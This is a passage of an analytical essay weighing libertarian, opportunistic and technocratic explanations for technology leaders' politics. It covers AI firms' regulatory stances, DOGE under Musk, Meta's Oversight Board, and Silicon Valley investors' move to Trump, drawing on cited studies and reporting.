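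Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Senators had tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could, for example, allow companies to share test results but forbid them to discuss prices or release dates.

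Anthropic then slowed down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

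At the 20% discount rate in the investor's example, a six-week delay reduces the value of future income by about 2%. The cost could be much higher if customers moved to a competitor's newer model. Anthropic accepted this cost without requiring its rivals to do the same, so the delay is better evidence of sincere concern than its endorsement of SB 53. But smaller-scale research continued, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company can also gain customers and political goodwill by appearing cautious.

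OpenAI made a proposal for the whole industry on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

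Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

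A perplexity limit would do more harm to a developer that relies on predicting text than to one that relies on reinforcement learning, so the two have reason to prefer different measures. Kaplan's technical objection may still be correct. If Anthropic proposed a measure on which its own models reached the limit first, self-interest would be a poor explanation for its criticism.

### Advantage or sincere concern

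Companies have most often asked for rules that they already followed. Facebook had adapted to GDPR, Anthropic was publishing safety plans, and OpenAI was building its monitoring system. This is what we should expect from a company seeking an advantage over its rivals, but a company that sincerely feared harm would also build the safeguard first and ask for the law later. Some other observations would separate the two motives better:

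- The company supports a rule that costs it more than its competitors.
- It asks for the rule before it has built what the rule requires.
- It keeps supporting the rule after an amendment removes its advantage.
- It makes the same requests in private meetings as in public.
- It supports a limit on AI development while it is behind, although the limit would make it harder to catch up.

There are few clear examples of a company backing a rule against its own interest. Musk's support for SB 1047 and OpenAI's for SB 1119 come closest. Anthropic's request for liability would have exposed it to a large new risk, but its competitors would have faced the same one. OpenAI's paper to EU officials suggests that its private lobbying did not match its public support for regulation. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web thought that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down,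 so support for a slowdown would be more convincing from a company in fifth place than from the leader.

The letters from AI companies are also evidence against the simplest version of the moat argument. OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly asked legislators to exempt small developers, whereas a company that mainly feared new competitors would have wanted the rules to cover them. The companies may still have had self-interested reasons for asking, since such exemptions make a bill easier to pass and start-ups are often their customers.

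| Position | Who would have paid | Libertarian account | Opportunistic account | Technocratic account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook asks for internet rules, 2019–2021 | All large platforms, especially those without Facebook's systems | Fits badly | Fits | Fits, since Facebook helped to design the rules |
| Meta supports age checks by app stores | Mainly Apple and Google | Fits badly | Fits well | Fits weakly |
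| Coinbase supports the stablecoin law, then rejects the Senate draft | Issuers first, then exchanges such as Coinbase | Explains only the rejection | Fits well | Fits weakly |
| OpenAI proposes licences but resists high-risk status in Europe | Leading developers, and later entrants most of all | Fits badly | Fits | Fits if OpenAI trusted an expert agency more |
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047 | The largest developers, including OpenAI | Fits partly, but OpenAI wanted federal rules | Fits, though the extra cost seems small | Fits partly, since OpenAI preferred federal experts |
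| Anthropic seeks changes to SB 1047, then cautiously favours it | The largest developers, including Anthropic | Fits badly | Fits the changes better than the request for liability | Fits, since developers would write their own safety plans |
| OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53 | Large developers without monitoring systems | Fits badly | Fits | Fits |
| OpenAI seeks relief from state AI laws, 2025 | People whom the state laws would have protected | Fits partly | Fits well | Fits if federal experts take over |
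| Six companies sign the White House accord | The companies, but without legal penalties | Fits, because it is voluntary | Fits | Fits, because they supervise themselves |
| Anthropic delays its own model | Anthropic | Compatible, but not predicted | Fits only if reputation repays the cost | Fits |

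## Do technology leaders want less government or a larger part in governing?

The White House accord would suit a libertarian, a profit-seeker or a technocrat. But if the technocratic account is right, some technology leaders would also say openly that they want to do part of the state's work, and any who gain public power would put engineers and software in charge rather than only shrink the state.

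### Why leaders say they make money

Nachtwey and Seidl (2020), in *The Solutionist Ethic and the Spirit of Digital Capitalism*, measured how often technology leaders and business writers use nine different moral justifications for making money. The market justification is that competition and profit benefit everybody, and the solutionist one is that entrepreneurs use technology to solve social problems. One speaker defended driverless cars because a million people die on the roads each year, which the sociologists counted as solutionist. Another said friendship was no excuse for failing to make a profit, which they counted as a market justification.

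Coders labelled 1,518 paragraphs by hand. An algorithm then estimated how common each justification was in the rest, without classifying each paragraph. Suppose the word "cure" appears in 30% of the paragraphs that coders called solutionist and in 5% of the others. If the word appears in 15% of the unlabelled paragraphs, about 40% of all unlabelled paragraphs should be solutionist, because 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. The real algorithm combines many such word patterns.

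| Source | Paragraphs | Solutionist justifications | Market justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, speeches and similar texts by about 30 technology billionaires, 2009–2018 | 2,326 | Most common | Close behind |
| Wired, a technology magazine, 1993–2019 | 1,514,839 | Considerable, and more common after the dot-com crash and the financial crisis | Prominent, especially in the 1990s |
| Harvard Business Review, 1985–2020 | 161,204 | Marginal | Prominent |

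The estimates put solutionist justifications ahead of market ones among the billionaires, but this lead may not be real. Nachtwey and Seidl tested the algorithm on paragraphs that coders had labelled and found its estimates roughly right, but warned against interpreting small differences. The large gap between the billionaires and Harvard Business Review is more reliable. The coders seldom confused solutionist and market justifications. In the hand-labelled sample, which mixed all three sources, they agreed on 167 market paragraphs and 99 solutionist ones, and split between the two labels on only 21. Most of their disagreements were about whether a paragraph clearly fitted any category.

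According to *Improving the world à la Silicon Valley* (Lorenz-Meyer, 2023), the published version of the study covered more than 1.7 million excerpts and reached the same conclusions. Nearly all of this material comes from Wired, and little of it comes from technology leaders. In the 2020 version, the leaders supplied about one paragraph in 700. Nachtwey and Seidl also chose texts in which leaders described their motives or broader beliefs. A founder who talks about curing disease in such an interview may talk mostly about revenue to her investors.

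### Merit, mission and democracy

Other very rich people also promise to improve the world. Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, approached the 100 richest people in technology but got only one face-to-face interview, so they analysed published texts instead. They collected 49,790 tweets from the 30 who had verified Twitter accounts in English, and the same number from a random sample of American users. They also examined the websites of 60 foundations that people on the list had set up, and letters from 17 who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth.

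The technology billionaires used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets, compared with 2,267 for ordinary users. Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the billionaires have a more meritocratic worldview. However, the list of merit words included "great", "edge", "plus" and any word beginning with "importan", so a tweet announcing a great new product would have counted as related to merit. "Great" was one of the billionaires' favourite words, so the difference may partly reflect advertising.

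Brockmann and colleagues compared the sense of mission in the 17 letters with that in other signatories' letters. They conclude in their abstract that technology billionaires often promise to make the world better but do not differ from other extremely wealthy people in this respect. In their discussion, they describe the technology group's vision as more expansive and positive. The group's letters contained more positive words for their length and about half as many religious ones, but these are differences of tone. If people who got rich from property or finance also say they want to improve the world, the promise is weak evidence of anything specific to technology.

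The results on democracy are harder to interpret. The billionaires used words related to democracy in 2.7% of their tweets and ordinary users in 1.4%, but the list included "popular", "convention" and "conference", so a tweet about a software conference would have counted. Brockmann and colleagues also report that the billionaires deny a connection between money and democracy, because words about the two subjects had a correlation of 0.01 in the billionaires' tweets and 0.05 in those of ordinary users. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Both figures are close to zero, and people may seldom mention two subjects together without denying that they are connected.

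The researchers call this logically inconsistent because the billionaires' words about power correlated with their words about money (0.21) and about democracy (0.11). But two things that each correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. Given those two figures, the correlation between words about money and words about democracy could be anything from about −0.95 to 0.99.

"Education" and "research" were among the most prominent words in the foundations' mission statements, but neither "state" nor "government" was among the top 50. The founders apparently wanted to help with tasks that governments usually perform. A foundation that pays for a school has some influence over its pupils' education, though much less than a ministry that sets the national curriculum.

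### Fourteen texts about AI

AI executives differ more from one another than their critics often suggest. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) studied 14 essays, articles and book chapters from 2017 to 2025, two each by Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. He coded sentences that showed excessive trust in technology and sentences that contradicted it. To score each text, he weighted these sentences, adjusted for length and subtracted the total for the second group from the total for the first.

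Ten of the texts combined a vision of a near-perfect future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13 texts, the writer acknowledged risks but always went on to justify them or propose more technology. Only Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged none. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy and Suleyman's 2024 article on containing AI were the most critical of blind faith in technology. Suleyman wanted "technical, cultural, legal, and political mechanisms" to keep AI under society's control, so he did not appear to think companies should govern alone.

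Five of the seven leaders scored higher in their later text. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, five or more would have risen about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general change. Pérez-Urbina cautions that differences between two texts may reflect the audience and occasion rather than the writer's convictions. Pichai, for instance, wrote in 2020 to explain why AI needed regulation and in 2025 for a summit that promoted AI investment. The scoring also treats merely reporting someone else's criticism as slightly favourable to technology, though another researcher might not.

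### What public statements can show

Public relations staff may have written many of these texts. Brockmann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that other billionaires can afford the same help and still write differently, and that staff presumably express their clients' views. This argument is persuasive about what leaders want the public to think, but much less so about what they believe, because a good speechwriter chooses what will please the audience.

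Statements deserve more trust when the speaker gives something up for them. Nachtwey and Seidl mention that Mark Zuckerberg refused to sell Facebook to Yahoo in 2006, and later explained that a company could act "as a steward of humanity". He turned down a fortune at 22, but he may have done so because he thought Facebook would soon be worth more, which it was.

An insincere mission can still affect what a company does. Nachtwey and Seidl argue that it helps recruit employees, who may hold managers to it, as Google's staff did when they protested against the company's work on military drones. It can also persuade officials to leave a company alone. For example, if Uber promises safer streets, a city council that restricts it seems to be accepting more accidents.

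None of these studies measured whether leaders wanted to govern, and solutionism does not imply that they do. An engineer who thinks that driverless cars will save lives needs permission to put them on the road but does not need to run the transport department. Nachtwey and Seidl code hostility to regulation as part of the market justification. They describe solutionists as people who blame social problems on inefficiency rather than unequal power or wealth, and who therefore look for an app that helps poor families budget before they consider a higher minimum wage. People with this attitude may want to avoid politics altogether.

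The engineer would be a technocrat only if she also thought that she or her company should make decisions for people who disagree. Researchers could look for this view directly by coding each statement about a public problem according to who should have the final say: customers, companies, experts, voters or courts. But a leader who wanted more political power might sensibly keep quiet about it.

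### The Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on 20 January 2025. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was its public leader until the end of May. No other technology leader in recent American history has had such a large part in running the federal government, so DOGE is the best available evidence of how such a leader uses public power.

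DOGE's original task was technocratic. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the founding order in *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (2026). Trump told DOGE to modernise federal technology and software, and told agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. Within weeks he also assigned DOGE staff to help reduce the federal workforce, remove regulations, and review contracts and grants. A temporary organisation at the centre of DOGE closed on 4 July 2026, as scheduled in the order, but the wider office could continue.

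#### What it cut

DOGE's best-known target was the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid. Musk boasted of feeding it into a wood chipper, and the administration closed it in July 2025. *El DOGE de Trump deja miles de muertos* (Crespí Ferrer, 2026) attributes thousands of deaths to the cuts in humanitarian aid.

The federal workforce shrank by about 216,000 people in 2025, according to ABC News' *Federal government paid employees $9.5 billion not to work in 2025* (2026). This was roughly 9% of civilian employees outside the postal service. Many left through a programme that let them resign but keep their pay for several months. The paid leave cost $6.7 billion, as Jeyaretnam reported in *Thanks to DOGE, Federal Employees Got Paid Billions to Not Work* (2026). The programme could still pay for itself. If a worker who earns $100,000 a year spends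 six months on leave, the government recovers the $50,000 within another six months, as long as it does not have to replace her.

DOGE also published a list of cancelled contracts, grants and leases, with claimed savings of $110 billion by July 2026. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) documents serious problems with this figure:

- DOGE did not use its own stated method for most of the savings on contracts.
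- It gave too little information to check the method behind 96% of the savings on grants.
- It claimed $1.7 billion from a Defense Department contract that the government never ended or reduced.
- Officials were already ending 108 of the 264 leases on the list when DOGE began.

GAO found potential savings in some of the contracts it reviewed. But nobody can tell from the list how much DOGE saved overall, and there will be no closing report on savings or job cuts, according to WTOP News' *DOGE won’t get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (2026). Musk had first spoken of cutting $2 trillion, but total federal spending rose in the 2025 financial year because pensions, health care and interest on the debt cost far more than the programmes DOGE targeted.

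A libertarian would want these cuts, although a careful one would have asked Congress to make them permanent. The poor records are hard to reconcile with the view that DOGE is a technocratic project, because people who think engineers should run the government on the grounds that they measure things well should be able to measure what they have saved.

#### What it took over

DOGE also gained power over the agencies that survived. An order in February 2025 generally limited them to one new employee for every four who left, and barred them from filling a vacancy if the leader of their DOGE team objected, unless the agency's head overruled the objection. Another order required agencies to build systems that recorded a written reason for each payment under a contract or grant. A small group close to the White House could therefore influence thousands of decisions that managers used to make alone.

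DOGE was a small group, with at least 206 people working for it (Newhouse, *How many worked for DOGE?*, 2026). GAO could not confirm that all of them had completed the required steps to avoid conflicts of interest (Newhouse, *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*, 2026). GAO later examined data security at six agencies but could not establish how much access DOGE had obtained. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's right to investigate (DiMolfetta, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, 2026).

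A libertarian can defend some of this, because a person who wants to shrink the state has to see its accounts and control its hiring. Combining personal data is harder to defend. DOGE staff worked on linking records from several agencies, partly to help find immigrants who were in the country illegally. If an official can search a family's tax, benefit and immigration records together, the state has more power over that family, even if it employs fewer people. Linking records suits a technocrat, who expects better data to lead to better decisions, but it should alarm a follower of Tim May or John Perry Barlow.

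DOGE staff used a technocratic method for a libertarian purpose when they built an AI tool to select federal rules for repeal. They hoped to eliminate about half of all federal rules. A libertarian could welcome fewer rules but should distrust the method, because Hayek's warning about distant planners also applies to using a program to assess thousands of rules from their text.

#### Which work went to private suppliers

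If DOGE had wanted engineers to run the state, it would probably have kept those the state already employed, but in March 2025 the government closed 18F, a team of about 90 technologists who built software for agencies. Musk had posted a month earlier that the group was "deleted". The Internal Revenue Service also ended Direct File, a free website that about 300,000 people had used to file their tax returns in 2025. Its users had to go back to private tax software, paper forms or an accountant. This helped companies such as Intuit, which makes TurboTax, but Musk did not own any of them.

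Immigration and Customs Enforcement ordered software worth about $30 million from Palantir in April 2025 to help it track and deport people. In September the government's purchasing agency let every federal agency use Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, for 42 cents over 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered their chatbots for a dollar. Agencies that get used to a chatbot at these prices may later pay the full price.

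There is no public evidence that DOGE itself chose Palantir or xAI. The purchases also do not transfer authority to the companies, because officials still decide whom to deport even if Palantir's software suggests where to look. They would come closer to doing so if officials routinely accepted a program's suggestions and could not explain them. Anyone appealing a decision would then have to challenge the output of a company's secret code.

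#### Effects on Musk's companies

Musk's critics have documented many benefits to his businesses. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025) puts the potential liability of Musk's companies in federal enforcement cases at $2.37 billion or more before Trump's inauguration, and notes that many of these cases later stalled or ended. Democracy Defenders Fund's *Trump Administration Has Benefited Elon Musk’s Businesses Across 25 Federal Agencies* (2026) reports at least $10 billion in new federal contracts since Musk left DOGE, along with smaller fines and looser restrictions.

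Both sources oppose the administration, and both totals need interpretation. Potential liability is the most the companies might have had to pay. If the government had a one-in-five chance of winning the full amount, dropping the cases would have saved them about $470 million on average. The contracts are payment for work, and SpaceX would have won some of them under any president because it launches more rockets than anyone else. Novelly (2026) reports in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms in congress* that Congress may ask how the military became so reliant on the company. If that reliance began long before 2025, DOGE can't explain much of it.

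A better test would compare the share of cases dropped against Musk's companies with the share dropped against similar companies. If agencies dropped, say, 60% of the cases against his companies and 55% of comparable cases, his position would explain little, but if they dropped only 10% of comparable cases, favouritism would be much more likely. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The administration also dropped cases against cryptocurrency exchanges that Musk did not own, which suggests a general retreat from enforcement.

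The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how hard it can be to separate the motives. The bureau protects borrowers and bank customers, and in 2024 it adopted a rule to supervise large payment apps. In January 2025 Musk's social network, X, announced a payment service with Visa. Days later DOGE staff entered the bureau, its acting head ordered employees to stop nearly all work, and Musk posted "CFPB RIP". Congress repealed the payment rule that spring. Musk may have wanted to help X, but conservatives had tried to weaken the bureau since its creation, and the repeal also helped Apple, Google and PayPal.

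Musk's time in government also cost him money. Protesters gathered at Tesla showrooms, and the company's profit was 71% lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Some of the fall had other causes, such as switching to a new version of its most popular car. But someone who cared only about profit would probably have left sooner, or sought the same favours more quietly.

#### How well each account fits

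| Action | Libertarian account | Opportunistic account | Technocratic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing USAID and cutting staff | Fits well | Fits weakly, since Musk's companies gained little | Fits badly |
| Closing 18F and Direct File | Fits well | Fits for tax-software companies, but not for Musk | Fits badly |
| Control over hiring and payments | Fits if the purpose was to shrink agencies | Fits weakly | Fits well |
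| Linking personal data | Fits badly | Fits for data companies | Fits well |
| Halting the consumer bureau's work | Fits well | Fits, because of X's payment service | Fits weakly |
| Dropping cases against Musk's companies | Fits only if other companies got the same treatment | Fits well | Fits badly |

DOGE's largest actions fit the libertarian account best. A technocratic government would have kept its own software engineers, and a purely selfish one would have had little reason to cut foreign aid. But the data projects and central controls gave the state new powers, so DOGE was not consistently libertarian. Musk may have wanted a smaller state that obeyed its leaders more closely. Many managers who buy a struggling company want the same from it, and Musk had cut most of Twitter's staff after he bought it in 2022.

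DOGE is also weaker evidence of what technology leaders want than its publicity suggests. Trump issued the orders, his cabinet carried out many of the cuts, and conservatives in Washington had wanted some of them for decades. Musk is unusual among technology leaders, too. The typical founder in the 2017 survey wanted more federal spending on the poor and might have run DOGE very differently.

### Meta's Oversight Board

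A company can also perform a public function without holding office. Meta decides what billions of people may post, subject to its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust to pay for the board, so that managers could not cut off its funding after an unwelcome ruling. The board judges cases by Meta's own rules and by international human rights standards.

The Oversight Board's most famous case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The company asked the board to decide whether he could return. In May the board ruled that the suspension was justified but that Facebook's rules did not allow an indefinite one, and it accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities. The board gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set a two-year suspension and restored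 his account in early 2023.

A company eager to govern would not have needed to ask the board. Zuckerberg may sincerely have wanted outsiders to settle such questions, since he had suggested an independent appeals body in 2018, or he may have wanted someone else to take the blame for a decision that would anger half the country. By refusing to choose the penalty, the board made itself less useful for deflecting blame and showed that its members were willing to embarrass the company that had created it.

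The board has much less influence over how Meta runs its platforms. Users send it hundreds of thousands of appeals in a typical year, and it rules on a few dozen. In 2022 it criticised a programme that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and business partners extra review before Meta decided whether to remove them. These reviews took more than five days on average, and a harmful post could reach millions of people in that time. The board concluded that the programme mainly served Meta's business interests. Meta accepted many of the board's recommendations, but was free to reject any of them.

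In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Zuckerberg presented the changes as a return to free expression, which a libertarian could support, but they also pleased Trump, who had threatened him with prison. In April, Meta's Oversight Board complained that the company had acted hastily and published no assessment of the risks to human rights. The board could still order Meta to remove individual posts, but only under rules that Meta could rewrite at any time.

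## Why some technology investors changed party, and what their money sought

Zuckerberg loosened Meta's rules after Trump had won the 2024 election, when every large company had a reason to please him. Several well-known investors, including some former supporters of Democrats, had backed Trump earlier. Their timing can help explain their motives. If a policy drove an investor away from the Democrats, it should have come before the switch, and the investors it cost the most should have been the most likely to leave.

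### Who moved

The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) calculated that billionaires from technology and finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans in 2020. In 2024 they gave about $509 million more to Republicans.

Elon Musk spent $294 million helping Republicans in 2024. The Post does not make clear whether the $509 million Republican lead includes his spending, but if it does, the lead among other donors was about $215 million. Some of that presumably came from financiers such as Stephen Schwarzman and Paul Singer, who did not get rich from technology. Rich people in other industries also favoured Republicans. The 100 wealthiest Americans gave Republicans more than 80% of their federal donations that year.

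Employees gave much less money, and nearly all of it went to the other side. The table shows donations to the two presidential candidates in the 2024 campaign. Starkville Daily News and ThePrint took the figures from OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money. The figures include donations from owners and family members as well as employees.

| Company | To Harris | To Trump | Harris's share |
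|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $2.16 million | About $55,000 | 98% |
| Amazon | $1 million | $116,000 | 90% |
| Microsoft | $1.1 million | $88,000 | 93% |
| Meta | $835,000 | $25,000 | 97% |

Jones (2024) found in *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* that workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX also gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. But Musk's $294 million was about 136 times what everyone at Alphabet gave Harris. The dollar total therefore reflects what a few people wanted, and counting donors instead would give a very different picture of the industry.

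The rest of the industry moved slightly to the right. *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* (Pardes and Burke, 2022) found that conservatives received 15% of the political donations from employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta in the 2022 elections, a larger share than in the two previous cycles. In Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, the Democratic share of the presidential vote fell from 72.6% in 2020 to 68.1% in 2024, according to Business Insider. Most voters there do not work in technology, so the county is only a rough guide to the industry.

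Prominent executives and investors split between the two parties. *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) added up individual donations from 2020 to September 2024. The top two donors were Democrats. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had each given more than $55 million. Thiel, Andreessen and Horowitz came next. The count left out money given through companies and non-profit groups, so it understates what some of the Republicans spent.

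An essay in The New York Review of Books in September 2024 listed Musk and about a dozen other senior figures who had declared for Trump, nearly all of them venture capitalists. Before Biden withdrew, eight of his campaign's 20 largest contributors also came from Silicon Valley. A good explanation therefore has to show why this small group moved to Trump when most people in the industry did not.

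### The investors' own account

In the "Little Tech Agenda", published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They promised to support any politician who helped start-ups and oppose any who did not, "regardless of party" or other views. Eleven days later, in the podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden*, they compared the two candidates' technology policies and chose Trump (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024).

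They had four main complaints about the Biden administration:

- **Cryptocurrency.** The Securities and Exchange Commission sued companies that sold tokens. The investors also accused regulators of pressing banks to close start-ups' accounts.
- **AI.** An executive order of October 2023 made developers of large models share the results of their safety tests with the government.
- **Mergers.** Regulators tried to stop large companies from buying start-ups.
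- **Taxes.** Biden proposed a minimum tax of 25% on households worth more than $100 million, and wanted to count the rise in value of assets they had not sold.

Cryptocurrency seems to have mattered most. Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) called it the complaint the two men took most personally. Their donations support this. Fortune (2024) reported that by July 2024 each had given more than $24 million in that election cycle, personally or through the firm. The firm had given $44 million to Fairshake, a super PAC that backs or opposes candidates according to their views on cryptocurrency. (A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give money to candidates.) If that $44 million is split equally between the two men, it makes up about nine-tenths of each man's total.

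The tax complaint is harder to explain by calculation, although the tax could have been a serious burden. If a founder's shares in a private company rise on paper from $100 million to $300 million, a 25% tax on the gain is $50 million, but she may be unable to sell any shares to pay it. Investors also set the value of private companies, and usually prefer it to be high. Under Biden's plan, the tax authorities would have decided the value, and a higher value would have meant a larger tax bill.

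But The New York Review of Books held that the proposed tax had no chance of passing Congress. If it would have cost an investor $100 million and had a 1% chance of becoming law, the expected cost was only $1 million. An investor who cared only about money should have worried more about the lawsuits already under way against cryptocurrency companies. Andreessen nevertheless said the tax had decided the matter for him. He may have feared that a milder version would follow, or been angry that a president would propose it at all.

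Andreessen's fears about AI also went well beyond the policy in force. In a January 2025 interview quoted by Mind Matters, he recalled asking how the government could possibly control AI. By his account, he was told that it had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same for mathematics or AI. The executive order asked companies for test results and mostly told agencies to write guidelines and studies.

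The dates fit the investors' account fairly well. Biden's appointees took over the securities and competition agencies in 2021, and the two men changed sides within four years. But interest rates also rose in that period, and American venture funds, which had raised a record $173 billion in 2022, raised 60% less in 2023. Regulators of cryptocurrency and mergers did not cause that drop. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Understanding the new Tech Right* (2024) that taxes and rules bother investors more in lean years, because in a boom they make money regardless. If he is right, higher interest rates explain some of the anger at Biden.

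Policy alone also does not explain why some investors changed party and others did not. David Cowan, a partner at Bessemer Venture Partners, told Fortune (2024) that venture capitalists had many practical reasons to support Trump, including higher profits and share prices. He backed Harris anyway, because he invested for the long term and feared the effects of growing inequality. His reason was as much about returns as Horowitz's, so two venture capitalists could both appeal to self-interest and choose different candidates.

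Thiel's part in the shift is hard to explain by profit. He co-founded Palantir, and his venture firm had invested in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and has put surveillance towers on the Mexican border. Both companies could expect more work under Trump. Yet Thiel had not donated to Trump's 2024 campaign by the time The New York Review of Books published its essay, and he had said that Trump's first administration was crazier and more dangerous than he expected. He had, however, given $15 million to JD Vance's Senate campaign, and Vance became Trump's running mate.

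The promise to ignore a politician's other views is evidence against the libertarian account. Trump wanted high tariffs and less immigration, both of which a libertarian has to count against him. The "Little Tech Agenda" called for more skilled immigration but did not mention tariffs. Supporting Trump would have been a much harder choice for two men who mainly wanted a smaller state than for two who mainly wanted friendlier treatment of start-ups.

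### Resentment

Andreessen told a different story after the election, in an interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He described an unspoken agreement that he called "the Deal". An entrepreneur would build a company, create jobs, get rich and give the money to charity. In return, journalists and politicians would admire him, and the government would take his side in disputes abroad. Andreessen had accepted these terms happily. He supported every Democratic presidential candidate from 1996 to 2016 except in 2012, when he preferred Mitt Romney.

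He thought the agreement started to break down in 2013, when young employees brought radical politics into social media companies and began to demand rules on hate speech and misinformation. After 2016, many progressives blamed Facebook for Trump's victory, and press coverage of the industry grew harsher. Smith thinks that people who are repeatedly attacked come to side with whoever opposes their attackers. He adds that resentful investors also had a practical reason to worry, since hostile articles often come before hostile laws.

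Several of the new Republicans complained of being ignored. In August 2021 Biden hosted electric-car makers at the White House but did not invite Musk, whose company made more electric cars than any other in America. Tesla's hostility to unions was reportedly the reason. Horowitz praised Obama for always being interested in what business had to say. The New York Review of Books concludes that these men missed respect as much as favourable policies.

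Resentment explains the tone of these investors' complaints better than it explains when they changed party. Andreessen says he was unhappy from 2013, but he still supported Hillary Clinton in 2016. He gave this account while spending half his time at Trump's Florida estate as an adviser, and people who change sides often remember their doubts as starting earlier than they did. Earlier, in July 2024, he had talked mainly about cryptocurrency, AI and taxes.

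Zuckerberg, the most criticised person, was also not the first to change party. Critics attacked him for years, but Brice and Rapp found no individual donations from him to candidates between 2020 and 2024. Andreessen may have taken the same criticism personally because he sat on Facebook's board, but Congress summoned Zuckerberg, not Andreessen, to answer it.

*Big Tech's Class War Politics* quotes a passage in which Farrell suggests that Democrats lost their faith in free markets at about the same time as Silicon Valley lost its faith that connecting people would improve the world. He rejects the idea that rude progressives drove their friends away. He borrows from the political economist Mark Blyth, who argues that in a crisis people no longer know what their interests are, so they look for ideas to help them work that out. This complicates the opportunistic account, which assumes that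 investors already know which policies would benefit them. An investor in 2022 might have wanted cheap credit, a merger, a defence contract or a rise in the price of Bitcoin, and no single party offered the best prospect of all four.

### Conflict with employees

Evgeny Morozov, the critic of solutionism, argues in *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* (The Ideas Letter, 2025) that the executives were reacting to a rebellion by their own staff. During Trump's first term, employees of Google, Microsoft and Amazon protested against work for the military and immigration police, and Amazon's staff also demanded stronger action on climate change. In his account, executives could not easily replace thousands of skilled engineers, so they attacked "woke" ideas and told staff that patriotism required them to do defence work. Alex Karp of Palantir, for example, said that people who did not want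 to side with the West should work elsewhere.

Morozov supports this with Selling and Strimling's study of political donations, which covered 200,000 employees. He writes that the technology industry had the third-widest political gap between workers and their bosses. This is a slight exaggeration, since Selling reported to the Institute for Futures Studies that it ranked fourth. The study does not show that the gap pushed any executive to the right.

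This theory does not fit most of the people who changed party. The largest protests took place at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose chief executives did not endorse Trump in 2024. Venture capitalists did, but their firms employ few engineers. They could still have feared protests at companies they had invested in, and Andreessen told The New York Times that some employees seemed to join companies in order to destroy them. But a president can do little about disputes within a company. As Smith remarks, an executive can close a diversity department whoever is president.

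Conflict with staff better explains why executives stopped defending progressive causes than why they gave money to Republicans. Employees also had less power to object after 2022, when technology companies were cutting jobs.

### Class interest

John Ganz, who writes about the American right, extends the argument from engineers to educated employees in general. His *Big Tech's Class War Politics*, written soon after the 2024 election, describes a struggle between entrepreneurs and the professional-managerial class. This class includes managers, civil servants, journalists and engineers, who run organisations or produce knowledge but do not own much. By the early 2020s, Ganz says, many of them were joining unions and supporting Bernie Sanders. Some entrepreneurs wanted to regain control by replacing them with software or making them easier to dismiss.

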